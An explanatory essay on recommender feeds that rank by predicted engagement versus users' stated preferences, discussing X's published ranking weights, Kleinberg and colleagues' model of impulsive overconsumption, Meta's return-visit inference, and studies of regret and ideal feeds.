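# Recommender systems that rank by what users say they want

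## How feeds rank by engagement, and what the alternative is

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person from a collection too large to look through. Online shops use these systems for products, and Netflix uses one for films. On social platforms, they produce the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open the app. Hardly anyone scrolls to the end, so the order largely determines what people see.

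Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicking, liking, sharing, commenting and watching. What people do with a post can differ from what they think of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to the limit of what the platform allows, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it (quoted in Cunningham, Pandey et al., *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 2024). The alternative is to rank by what users say they want in ratings, survey answers or typed requests to the feed, which Meta announced for Facebook in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026).

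### One request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code for its "For You" feed. According to the accompanying documentation (X, 2026), the system first loads the user's recent likes, replies and reposts, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts by retrieving recent posts from followed accounts and searching everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system selects the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

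A further model, of the transformer type that also underlies chatbots, takes the user's history and the surviving posts as input. For each post separately it estimates fifteen probabilities. Eleven concern actions that X counts in a post's favour, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering on it. The other four concern pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system then combines the fifteen estimates into a ranking score:

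Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability that this user will take action *i* on this post. X's engineers choose the weight wᵢ, which is positive for welcome actions and negative for the four unwelcome ones. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

Facebook ranks posts in much the same way. Meta says it collects an inventory of posts, computes thousands of signals about them, makes predictions with more than 100 models, and adds the predictions up into a "relevance score". Cunningham and colleagues write that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, though a full system often has hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

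The ranking depends heavily on the weights, which outsiders seldom see. X released its working values in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not the number of people who already have, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Many people thought it did until X's developers added a note to the code. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have any influence on the score.

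The table applies the sum to three invented posts. It uses X's August weights for likes, replies and "not interested", and leaves out the other actions. The last column shows what the user would say if asked.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score | User's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's taunt about a local election | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.224 | 2 out of 5 |
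| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4 out of 5 |
| A doctor's explanation of insomnia | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.088 | 5 out of 5 |

The taunt's score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 − 43.2 × 0.002, or 0.010 + 0.300 − 0.086. Nearly all of the positive part comes from the chance that the user will write an angry reply. The taunt ranks first, and the feed runs in the reverse order of the user's ratings, which the formula doesn't include. If the weight on replies drops from 5 to 2 and every prediction stays the same, the photograph leads with 0.097, the doctor follows with 0.058, and the taunt falls to last with 0.044. The order changes only because someone chose a different weight for replies.

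That decision changes often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that when Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. According to Mick's reading of later releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like rose to 0.708 and the "not interested" penalty grew to −55.72. X also wrote rules that would remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rules are in force.

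A study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* attributes the mismatch between the feed and users' values to differences among kinds of engagement (404 Media, *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). According to the Hindi-language news site ABP Live, the study drew on 715 American users and found that people tend to like posts they agree with and reply to posts they dispute. The feed gives replies more weight than likes, so users who dispute a kind of post see more of it.

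These formulas do include some stated preferences. Users can tell the platform something about what they want by pressing "not interested", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that the high weight Twitter gave this signal in 2023 let users improve their feeds with a little effort. Facebook also uses surveys to predict whether a user would call a post "worth your time". The difference between ranking by behaviour and ranking by statements is therefore how much of the score comes from statements.

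### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Users produce behavioural data just by scrolling, which leaves a record of what they stopped at and what they passed over, while a rating requires them to break off and form an opinion. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) criticise the reliance on behaviour in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, but acknowledge that behavioural data are far more plentiful than ratings and very good at predicting what users will do next. They also cite Amatriain's conclusion, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". Few users give deliberate instructions. At most of the platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report, no more than a few percent of users touched any ranking control apart from following accounts.

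Platforms also have a commercial reason to rank by engagement, because people come back to feeds that do. Several platforms have kept groups of users on feeds in roughly chronological order, sometimes for years, and compared them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 a similar change cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

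These comparisons support a narrower claim than people usually draw from them. In each case the winning feed was the platform's full production system, including its quality filters, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement. They also measured only viewers, so they could not detect effects on the people who write the posts. The public figures cover time spent and posts seen. The evidence on *retention*, meaning whether users return over days, weeks or months, is mostly what platform staff reported at the workshop, though those staff had run the experiments and agreed with one another.

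Even a company that cares about retention can't easily put it into the ranking formula, because retention is measured per person over a long period and nobody can observe which of several thousand posts brought someone back. Finding the weights that maximise it takes many large, slow experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do it. Clicks and replies attach to single posts and arrive within seconds, so companies use engagement as a proxy for retention. This proxy sometimes fails. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well; clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who were slightly more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

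Platforms have mostly responded to such failures by looking for better behaviour to measure. In October 2026, X announced new models that predict how long someone will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention just as well as a useful explanation.

### Different things people mean by "want"

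A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a user wants from what the user does. A *stated preference* is what the user says they want to see or found valuable, whether in a survey, a rating or an instruction. An *ideal preference* is a stated preference about what the user would like to want or consume, as opposed to what they usually choose. For example, a woman who watches celebrity gossip every evening reveals a preference for gossip. She may say in a survey that last night's clip was funny, but name documentaries when asked what she would like to watch in the evenings.

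Arguments about "listening to users" often conflate four kinds of user statement. Suppose the same woman has just watched gossip clips for an hour. She could make all four kinds that evening without contradicting herself. She might give the last clip four stars, which is a rating of an item. She might want fewer such clips from tomorrow because she has had enough, which is a wish about the feed. She might regret the hour even though she has no complaint about any clip. And she might feel that she ought to be better informed, which is a value she holds about herself.

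A designer would have to handle each statement differently. A star rating applies to one clip, so engineers can train a model on it to estimate her rating of similar clips. The wish covers a whole category of clips over the coming days, and works more like a setting. Regret is about a stretch of time. If every clip was fine but the hour was too long, reordering the clips won't help, and the remedy may be a place to stop. The value doesn't specify any clips, so somebody has to decide which videos would make her "better informed", based on their own idea of what being informed requires.

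### The case for listening, and the reply

Ekstrand and Willemsen argued early on against relying on behaviour alone. They use "behaviorism" to mean a set of habits in their field: preferring clicks to ratings as input, judging systems by experiments on user activity rather than by asking users about their experience, and ignoring what people say whenever it disagrees with what they do. They want to keep behavioural data but also use what users say when designing the application, choosing the algorithm, making recommendations and evaluating the results.

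Ekstrand and Willemsen argue partly from respect for users. A measure such as click-through rate already reflects a judgement about what makes a recommendation good, and users who cannot speak to the designers can only accept or reject that judgement. Ekstrand and Willemsen also question what behaviour is evidence of, since people may choose something because nothing better was on offer. They borrow an example from Neil Hunt of Netflix, who told a conference in 2014 that the company's main measure, whether people watch, cannot distinguish a subscriber who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

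When someone says one thing and does another, they argue, there are two possibilities. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case a system does well to disregard the statement and follow the behaviour. Or the person may be dissatisfied with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations from past behaviour will only reinforce it. Their examples of the dissatisfied kind include people trying to eat better and people whose feeds are full of posts they read in order to hate. This is the crux of the paper, and it is an argument with no experiment behind it. Both kinds of person leave the same record of clicks. Ekstrand and Willemsen give no test for telling them apart, beyond asking, and asking is what the other side distrusts. (The formal models of inconsistent preference that came later take up this problem.)

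In *Watch What Users Do, Don't Listen to What They Say*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen gives several reasons to distrust what users say. One is the "query effect", in which people who are asked a question produce an answer even if they had no opinion beforehand. People also predict badly whether they would use a feature that does not exist yet, misremember what they did last month, and shade their answers to be polite or to look good. His example is YouTube, where frequent users complain that the site keeps recommending videos they have already seen. Yet viewing data, he writes, show that users click on those repeats at a much higher rate than on new suggestions.

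Nielsen's warnings are sound for the surveys he has in mind, which ask about imagined features and half-remembered habits. They apply less to a question about a post the user saw ten seconds ago, which requires little prediction or recall, although politeness and vanity can still affect the answer. The YouTube example, for which he cites no figures, supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. The clicks show that the complaint predicts clicking poorly, but not whether the complainers were wrong about what they enjoy. They might have been happier with something new and clicked on the familiar song because it was there. Amatriain's "almost always" has a similar limit if "better" means that users respond more, because a system built to predict responses should do better when responses are the measure.

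A feed ranked by survey answers would have the same advantage in an experiment that measures survey answers. Comparing the two feeds therefore requires a measure of benefit that neither is built to optimize, and someone has to choose it. It could be retention, or what people say weeks later about the time they spent. If it is an ideal preference, the person who words the question influences the result. The evidence has to show whether users are better off when a feed follows what they say they want, and by whose measure.

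## Why people engage with things they do not want

Ekstrand and Willemsen left open how to tell satisfied users from dissatisfied ones by their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The company in their model wants only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it goes wrong because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

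In their example, a guest at a party sits next to a bowl of potato chips and soon finds that she has eaten nearly all of them. The host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips and want more, or she may be hoping that somebody will put the bowl out of reach. A host who judges by consumption refills it either way, and in the second case makes things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad for the same reason would do no harm. A platform is in a harder position than the host, because it can search an enormous stock of content for whatever people consume most, and it can't easily tell whether that content is more like chips or salad.

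### Two selves in one session

The model treats the user as two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. *System 2* looks ahead and weighs the session against other uses of the time. Psychologists use these names too, but Kleinberg and colleagues treat them as convenient labels. Posts or videos arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay or leave.

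Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄, the *value* of the content, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- W is what system 2 would have got from doing something else for the length of one item.
- q, the *span*, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested. With probability 1 − q it has had enough and gains nothing from the rest of the session.
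- p, the *moreishness*, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries the user on to another.

A session then has two parts. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. After that comes an overrun, which lasts until an item fails to appeal to system 1. If the last wanted item already fails to appeal, there is no overrun at all, and on average it lasts p/(1 − p) items. Each of those costs the user W, since she gets nothing from the item and could have been elsewhere. Adding the parts gives the expected session length E[T] and the expected utility E[S]:

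E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking the likely overrun into account. If E[S] would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. She can make this decision without knowing p or q, as long as she has a fair idea of whether her visits are worth it.

When p is zero, there is no overrun, so sessions get longer only because users stay interested for longer. As long as the items remain as valuable, longer sessions then mean happier users. Engagement ranking assumes this case.

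### A worked case

Suppose an item is worth 4 to an interested user and her alternative is worth 1. With p and q both at 0.5, she consumes two wanted items and one unwanted one, so her session is 3 items long and her utility is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The table shows what happens when engineers change the feed but keep the value of the items at 4.

| Feed | p | q | Expected session length | Expected utility |
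|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 14 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 2 |
| Even more moreish content | 0.85 | 0.5 | 7.7 items | 0.3 |
| Extremely moreish content | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Average session length doubles whether engineers raise q to 0.8 or p to 0.8, but utility nearly triples in one case and falls by more than half in the other. The two changes would look equally successful in an experiment that measured only average session length.

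More detailed records of session length would not help distinguish the feeds with six-item sessions. Session length is the sum of two random waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, minus one item. Swapping q and p doesn't change the distribution of this sum, so these feeds produce exactly the same mix of short and long sessions. The value v̄ affects only whether the user turns up, not how long the session lasts.

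The bottom rows of the table show the sudden quitting that Kleinberg and colleagues set out to explain. As p rises, sessions get longer and utility falls, until the user expects to lose by visiting and stops. In this example she stops when p passes 6/7, just after her sessions reach their maximum of eight items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the level where the user gains nothing. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often heavy users.

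Session length falls sharply only once partly because the model assumes that interest ends all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. As content becomes more moreish in this version, session length repeatedly rises and then drops abruptly, because system 2 decides to leave one item sooner each time, and engagement still conflicts with utility.

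### Which way the content changes

In practice, content seldom becomes more moreish without changing in other ways. A funnier video may appeal more to system 1 and also be worth more to system 2. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p, while q stays at 0.5. At p = 0, the user's sessions last two items and her utility is 4. At p = 0.5, they last three items and her utility is 5. Beyond that point, her utility falls because the overrun outweighs the extra fun. At p = 0.8, she stays for six items and her utility is 3.2. In this example, engagement is a good guide to utility only up to p = 0.5.

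Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of content open to a platform its *content manifold*, a surface in the space of p, q and v̄. The platform moves along this surface when it changes what it shows, without knowing its position. They prove that if the most engaging point on the surface is worse for users than the best available point, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second case is someone who wants to fix a tap and gets a series of ten videos when one short video would have been enough.

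The example of the long repair series does not depend on an impulsive self. When p is zero throughout, the user never loses control. Items worth 4 with a span of 0.5 then give two-item sessions and a utility of 6, while items worth 2 with a span of 0.8 give five-item sessions and a utility of 5. The platform still gains engagement at the user's expense by showing her the second kind.

One theorem also shows that maximising session length leaves the user close to her best outcome if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Whether any real feed meets these conditions is an empirical question.

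The layout of an app also affects moreishness. When a site suggests several videos to watch next, each thumbnail might tempt system 1. If each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, a page of ten has about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. More suggestions also give system 2 better options, so the best number depends on both effects. Choosing the number that maximizes session length will often produce too many suggestions, although in theory it can also produce too few.

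### What else behaviour could reveal

This is an *identification problem*. Different combinations of hidden quantities produce the same observations, so more observations of the same kind don't help tell the combinations apart. A platform needs either a different kind of observation or an assumption that rules out some of the combinations.

The number of visitors may help show whether people want what they engage with. As a feed becomes harder to stop using, people with good alternatives stop visiting, while the rest stay longer. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors therefore suggest that the feed is holding people with content they do not want. A company will miss this pattern if it averages session length only over the people who visited.

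Another clue is how people respond to a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a "take a break" notice as an item that has little value, does not pull on system 1 and leaves system 2's interest intact. Suppose one item in ten is such a notice. In the table's feed with p = 0.8, sessions shrink from 6 items to 4.8 and utility rises from 2 to 3.2. In a feed with p = 0.1, sessions barely change and the user loses a little from the interruption. A sharp drop in session length after breaks are introduced would therefore suggest moreish content. But this inference depends on the designer's guess about how a break affects p, q and v̄, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that data alone cannot establish those effects.

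The remaining option is to ask users. If a survey at the end of each session accurately measured the session's utility, a few answers could distinguish the two feeds, which no amount of session data can do. In the feed whose content stays interesting, users would report more utility the longer they had stayed. In the feed with p = 0.8, reported utility would peak at sessions of three items, and after more than ten items the average user would be worse off than if she had never opened the app.

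### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) try to infer what users want without asking them. They argue that returning to an app the next day is a more considered decision than watching one more clip. They expect people to keep returning to something that benefits them, while the pull of an impulsive session wears off. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users either visit or stay away. The Meta researchers instead use a rate of visits that rises and falls with users' experience on the app.

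They use a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. (Seismologists use such models for aftershocks.) The rate at which a user opens the app at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where the sum runs over all the user's past sessions and t′ is the time of each. The constant μ is a baseline. Every session adds an impulsive boost of size α₁, which fades at rate β₁, and a boost of size α₂ from its value to the user, which fades at rate β₂. The decisive assumption is that the impulsive boost fades faster. In the authors' simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2% of the impulsive boost is left, compared with 37% of the other.

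The size of each boost depends on what the session contained. The system describes each item with a list of numbers, as X does when it searches for candidate posts. Each user has two such lists, one for what is moreish to her and one for what is useful to her. The system finds the lists and fading rates that make the observed timing of her visits most probable. It then ranks items only by how well they match her "useful" list.

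Agarwal and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. If the two fading rates differ, only one set of parameters fits the pattern of visits, and the estimates approach it as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the system already knows the item descriptions, that sessions vary enough to cover every dimension of taste, and that there is a period during which the user would see the same items whenever she came. It also assumes that the content of a session does not depend on when the user visited before. This last condition fits real feeds worst, because they choose items based on a user's recent activity, which often depends on when she last came.

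The tests used data generated from the model, with 1,000 items and one simulated user. With enough data, the method recovered the hidden parameters, and ranking by the recovered "useful" list achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by both lists, a proxy for ranking by engagement, achieved almost half that utility even when the lists conflicted only slightly. When the fading rates were equal, the method could not separate the lists.

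In the test that varied the fading rates, "enough data" meant 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from the simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would solve the shortage if people who look similar in the data also have similar conflicts between impulse and interest.

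A deeper problem would remain even with unlimited data. The model can separate a fast-fading influence from a slow-fading one, but the researchers chose to label the slow one "utility". A habit of checking for messages, or the worry that friends are talking without you, could bring someone back for years, and the model would count that pull as utility. The authors say that they do not model long-term addiction, and they cite evidence that utility and retention tend to go together. The method therefore assumes that people want what they keep returning to. This is more plausible than assuming that they want what they click on, but nobody has checked it in this model against what real users say they want.

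*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) instead ties return visits to ratings. In its model, a user returns more often when the utility of the items, inferred from her ratings, exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. This alone would let good recommendations increase use without limit, so the model also includes an interest level that falls with extended consumption. A platform can therefore overfeed a user with items she rates highly, even if she has no impulsive self.

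### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

If impulsive behaviour misrepresents what people want, an algorithm should make worse errors when the behaviour it learns from is more impulsive. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* for one kind of impulse, the tendency to favour one's own group. They chose it because psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones.

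In the first experiment, 981 people recruited online each picked four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, under a randomly assigned name that signaled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, which the instructions described as very little time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Hurried participants chose films recommended by out-group members about 18% of the time, and were 3.1 points more likely to choose those recommended by their own group.

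The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same held-out participants. The recommender trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

In a repeat with 753 white men, choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the hurried group (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the recommenders trained on these choices still favoured own-group films, by 3.3 places with hurried data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and then converts small differences in predicted clicks into differences in rank. The repeat is therefore good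 evidence that ranking can magnify a faint tendency, but poor evidence about the effect of haste, because the hurried choices were no more biased than the unhurried ones.

The researchers tested whether this happens outside the laboratory by examining two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed learns from scrolling and reacting, while "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, learns from decisions about whom to add. In a separate survey of 300 people, users described adding friends as the more deliberate activity. For the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens and rated each personal post among the first 60 items from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Facebook's ranking partly followed these ratings, but among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of their own race ranked higher. Posts from friends of the user's own race in the least-wanted quarter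 ranked nearly as high as posts from friends of other races in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The same pattern appeared among Hindu and Muslim users in India, with religion in place of race.

The audits fit the theory, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the behaviour behind them. Users might also have politely overstated their interest in posts from friends of another race. Agan and colleagues reply that the same politeness should then have appeared in users' answers about friend suggestions. That reply is weaker than it looks, because those answers were about how familiar each person was, which politeness is less likely to distort than answers about what users want to see.

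If haste does distort the data, platforms could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by giving more weight to actions that take some thought. Writing a reply takes more thought than pausing over a post, yet X's users tend to reply to posts they dispute.

### Are there really two selves?

Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's utility as the user's own, and say that they are taking the long-run self's perspective. Whether that self deserves such authority is partly a question of values, but the model can show how much the choice matters. System 1 gets something out of each item that appeals to it, and the formula for E[S] leaves this out. In the worked case, the starting feed contains 1.5 such items per session, and the moreish feed, with p = 0.8, contains 4.8. If each of these items gives a moment's pleasure worth *c*, and this pleasure counts, total utility is 5 + 1.5*c* for the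 starting feed and 2 + 4.8*c* for the moreish one. The moreish feed then has higher total utility once *c* exceeds about 0.9, which is less than a quarter of what an interested system 2 gets from an item.

A critic could fairly say that the model finds harm because it leaves out half of the person. In the model's defence, the user herself, knowing about the pleasure, would sometimes rather not open the app. But she also makes that choice in a particular mood, and session lengths contain no information about *c*. The model does count pleasure that system 2 endorses, as part of v̄, and excludes only the pleasure she would, on balance, have skipped.

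Another possibility is that a person has one self whose wants depend on the circumstances. She may want gossip after a long day and documentaries on a Sunday morning, and endorse both choices. Her answers to a survey on Sunday would then differ from what she watched on Tuesday, although neither was a mistake. The value of her time also varies. In the feed with p = 0.8, a six-item session yields a utility of 2 when her time is worth 1 per item. When she is in bed with a cold and her time is worth 0.2 per item, the same session yields 6.8. A platform that cut her off at the same point on both days would help her on at most one of them.

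The film experiment is also consistent with people having a single set of preferences. Agan and colleagues argue that if a recommender's name were useful information about a film, it should have influenced the unhurried choices as well. But people with time to read the reviews have less need of a name. One hurried participant complained of having no time to read any recommendations, and someone in that position may rely on whatever she can take in at a glance. The algorithm would still learn something misleading about her considered tastes, but the cause would be a lack of information rather than a second set of preferences.

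The two accounts predict different things. Someone in conflict with herself should be willing to restrict her future choices, for instance by switching off autoplay or scheduling breaks, and more so as the feed becomes harder to stop scrolling. Someone whose wants change with the occasion has no reason to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest watching whether more users choose to add breaks as a platform optimises for engagement. Low take-up would be hard to interpret, though, because on most platforms hardly anyone uses the controls for any reason.

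## Asking people what they value and what they regret

Researchers who ask users what they want have to decide when to ask. Before opening an app, a user can describe the feed she wants or predict how much she will like a particular film. After closing it, she can say whether she regrets the visit.

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, based *YouTube Regrets* (2021) on volunteers' complaints about regrettable videos. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues had smartphone users rate their own sessions every evening. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave young adults coins to divide among posts for an ideal feed. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared people's forecasts of their own film ratings with the ratings they later gave.

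| Task | What the researchers asked | When | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a video | Is this video regrettable? (The word was left undefined on purpose.) | With the video's page open | 1,662 volunteers in 91 countries |
| Rate a session | "I feel regret about this phone use session", on a seven-point scale of agreement | At 8 p.m. the same day | 17 Android users in the United States |
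| Divide ten coins | How much would you like to see similar content in your ideal social media news feed? | Just after using a mock feed | 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 |
| Forecast a rating | How do you think you would rate this film, from half a star to five? | Before seeing the film | 277 members of a film site |

### Regret after use

Mozilla offered a browser extension with a button for reporting the YouTube video on the screen. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed it, and fewer than one in twenty sent a report. The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, which made it possible to calculate reporting rates. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla's report gives the difference as 40%, although the published rates imply about 45%.

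The report also stresses that 71% of complaints concerned recommended videos. That figure means little by itself, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of viewing time. The comparison of rates is better evidence, but people may be less likely to complain about a video they searched for, and so partly chose, than about one YouTube recommended.

Many of the complaints were about what YouTube should recommend, rather than about wasted time. One volunteer was watching a video about election misinformation and was surprised when YouTube suggested a video that denied climate change. The volunteer could object to that suggestion without watching more than a few seconds of the video. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged the videos by YouTube's own rules. Mozilla estimates from their judgments that only 12.2% of the reported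 videos should have been taken down or kept out of recommendations. Stricter enforcement of the rules would therefore not have resolved most of the complaints.

Some volunteers also shared up to five of the last pages they had visited before the report. In 43.3% of these cases, the reviewers thought the regretted recommendation was unrelated to the videos before it. This doesn't fit the idea that YouTube keeps giving viewers more of what they can't resist. But YouTube may have based the recommendation on something the viewer had watched earlier than those five pages.

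The volunteers were not typical viewers, because they had answered a call from an organisation that was campaigning against YouTube's recommendations and had already published 28 stories of people who came to harm. Some groups may also report videos more readily than others. Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 videos per 10,000, compared with 11.0 elsewhere, and Mozilla accepts that cultural differences in reporting could partly explain the gap. The rates also don't show how much of their viewing people regret. Volunteers made only one report for every 720 recommended videos, but a viewer who regrets spending an evening on mildly amusing clips has no single video to report.

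Guo and colleagues avoided this last problem by asking about whole sessions, including ones participants would not have complained about. Their app selected some of each participant's phone sessions over one week. Whenever participants opened an app in one of these sessions, they saw a prompt to give their reason, with options such as communicating, getting information or having no specific goal. The phone then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. participants looked through the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session.

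Across 3,946 app sessions, participants most regretted the ones they had started with no specific goal, followed by the ones they had started to browse social media. Sessions for entertainment and sessions for information came next, with no detectable difference between them. Participants regretted sessions for communication less, and sessions for getting things done least.

The researchers then used an AI model, GPT-4o, to classify 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit according to what the person was doing. The model's labels matched those of human coders on about 79% of a test sample. Participants regretted looking at recommended posts more than looking at posts from accounts they followed, and regretted both more than searching or messaging. They regretted reading comments about as much as looking at recommended posts.

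The earlier study *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho et al., 2021) also compared features within apps. As Guo and colleagues summarise it, people regretted passive uses such as viewing a feed more than active ones such as searching and messaging. They also regretted it when recommendations sidetracked them from what they had come to do. In the 2024 study, too, participants who opened a social media app to communicate ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more than others.

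In these studies, people regretted recommended content more than content they went looking for. The shared finding is more convincing because the studies have different weaknesses. They can't show whether regret has grown since 2021, because complaints per video and ratings of sessions are not on the same scale.

These findings also don't establish what causes the regret. One participant told Guo and colleagues that using Facebook was less regrettable as a deliberate break than as a way to put off a task, though the feed could be identical both times. If people turn to recommended posts mainly when they are procrastinating, some of the regret they report about those posts will come from postponing the task, and a better ranking won't remove it. In the researchers' regression, regret was associated with the type of content, the stated reason for opening the app and the length of use, but the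 list of reasons didn't include avoiding something else. The sample was also small and unusually educated, with ten of the 17 participants holding a professional or doctoral degree.

### An ideal feed

Kim and colleagues first gave each participant one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with a timer running and instructions to react instinctively. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. The researchers classed half of the posts in each set as high quality: news from a reliable outlet, a fact-check and two science posts. The rest came from an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy page and two fiercely partisan pages. Participants engaged about equally with both kinds in the mock feed but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts.

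The researchers counted a gap between behaviour and stated preference only when someone engaged with low-quality content and gave that kind of content no more than one coin. They judged reliability partly by scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. This definition excludes gaps in the opposite direction. A man who dutifully likes every fact-check but gives most of his coins to a partisan page that makes him laugh would have no gap by this measure, even though a feed based on his likes would poorly match his stated preferences. The study therefore can't show that people's ideals are generally more serious than their behaviour.

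The cut-off of one coin, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a wish to avoid that kind of content, may also be too lenient. Anyone who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts gives six of them only one coin each. If the rule applies to each kind of post separately, a nearly indifferent person shows a gap as soon as she likes one low-quality post. Of the 38 people who passed the initial screening, 34 met the definition.

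The researchers left out the four who didn't, because they wanted to interview people about gaps, not measure how common gaps are. That was a reasonable way to choose interviewees, but it means the contrast between engagement and coins among the final 20 partly reflects this selection. Participants also reacted to the mock feed against the clock but had time to think about the coins, so some of the gap could be a difference between hurried and unhurried choices. Giving half of the participants an unhurried feed would have helped to show how much haste contributed.

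In the interviews, participants designed a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They ranked or threw out fifteen posts and explained their choices. Then they saw the same posts ranked by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly generated feeds did. Most participants also preferred their own feeds, but this is weak evidence for ranking by stated preference, because they had just spent twenty minutes making them and the engagement feed was not personalised.

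When explaining their choices, participants talked mostly about balance and trustworthiness, and only five of the 20 mentioned entertainment. But they were designing a news feed for somebody else, so their answers may not show how much entertainment people want in their own feeds.

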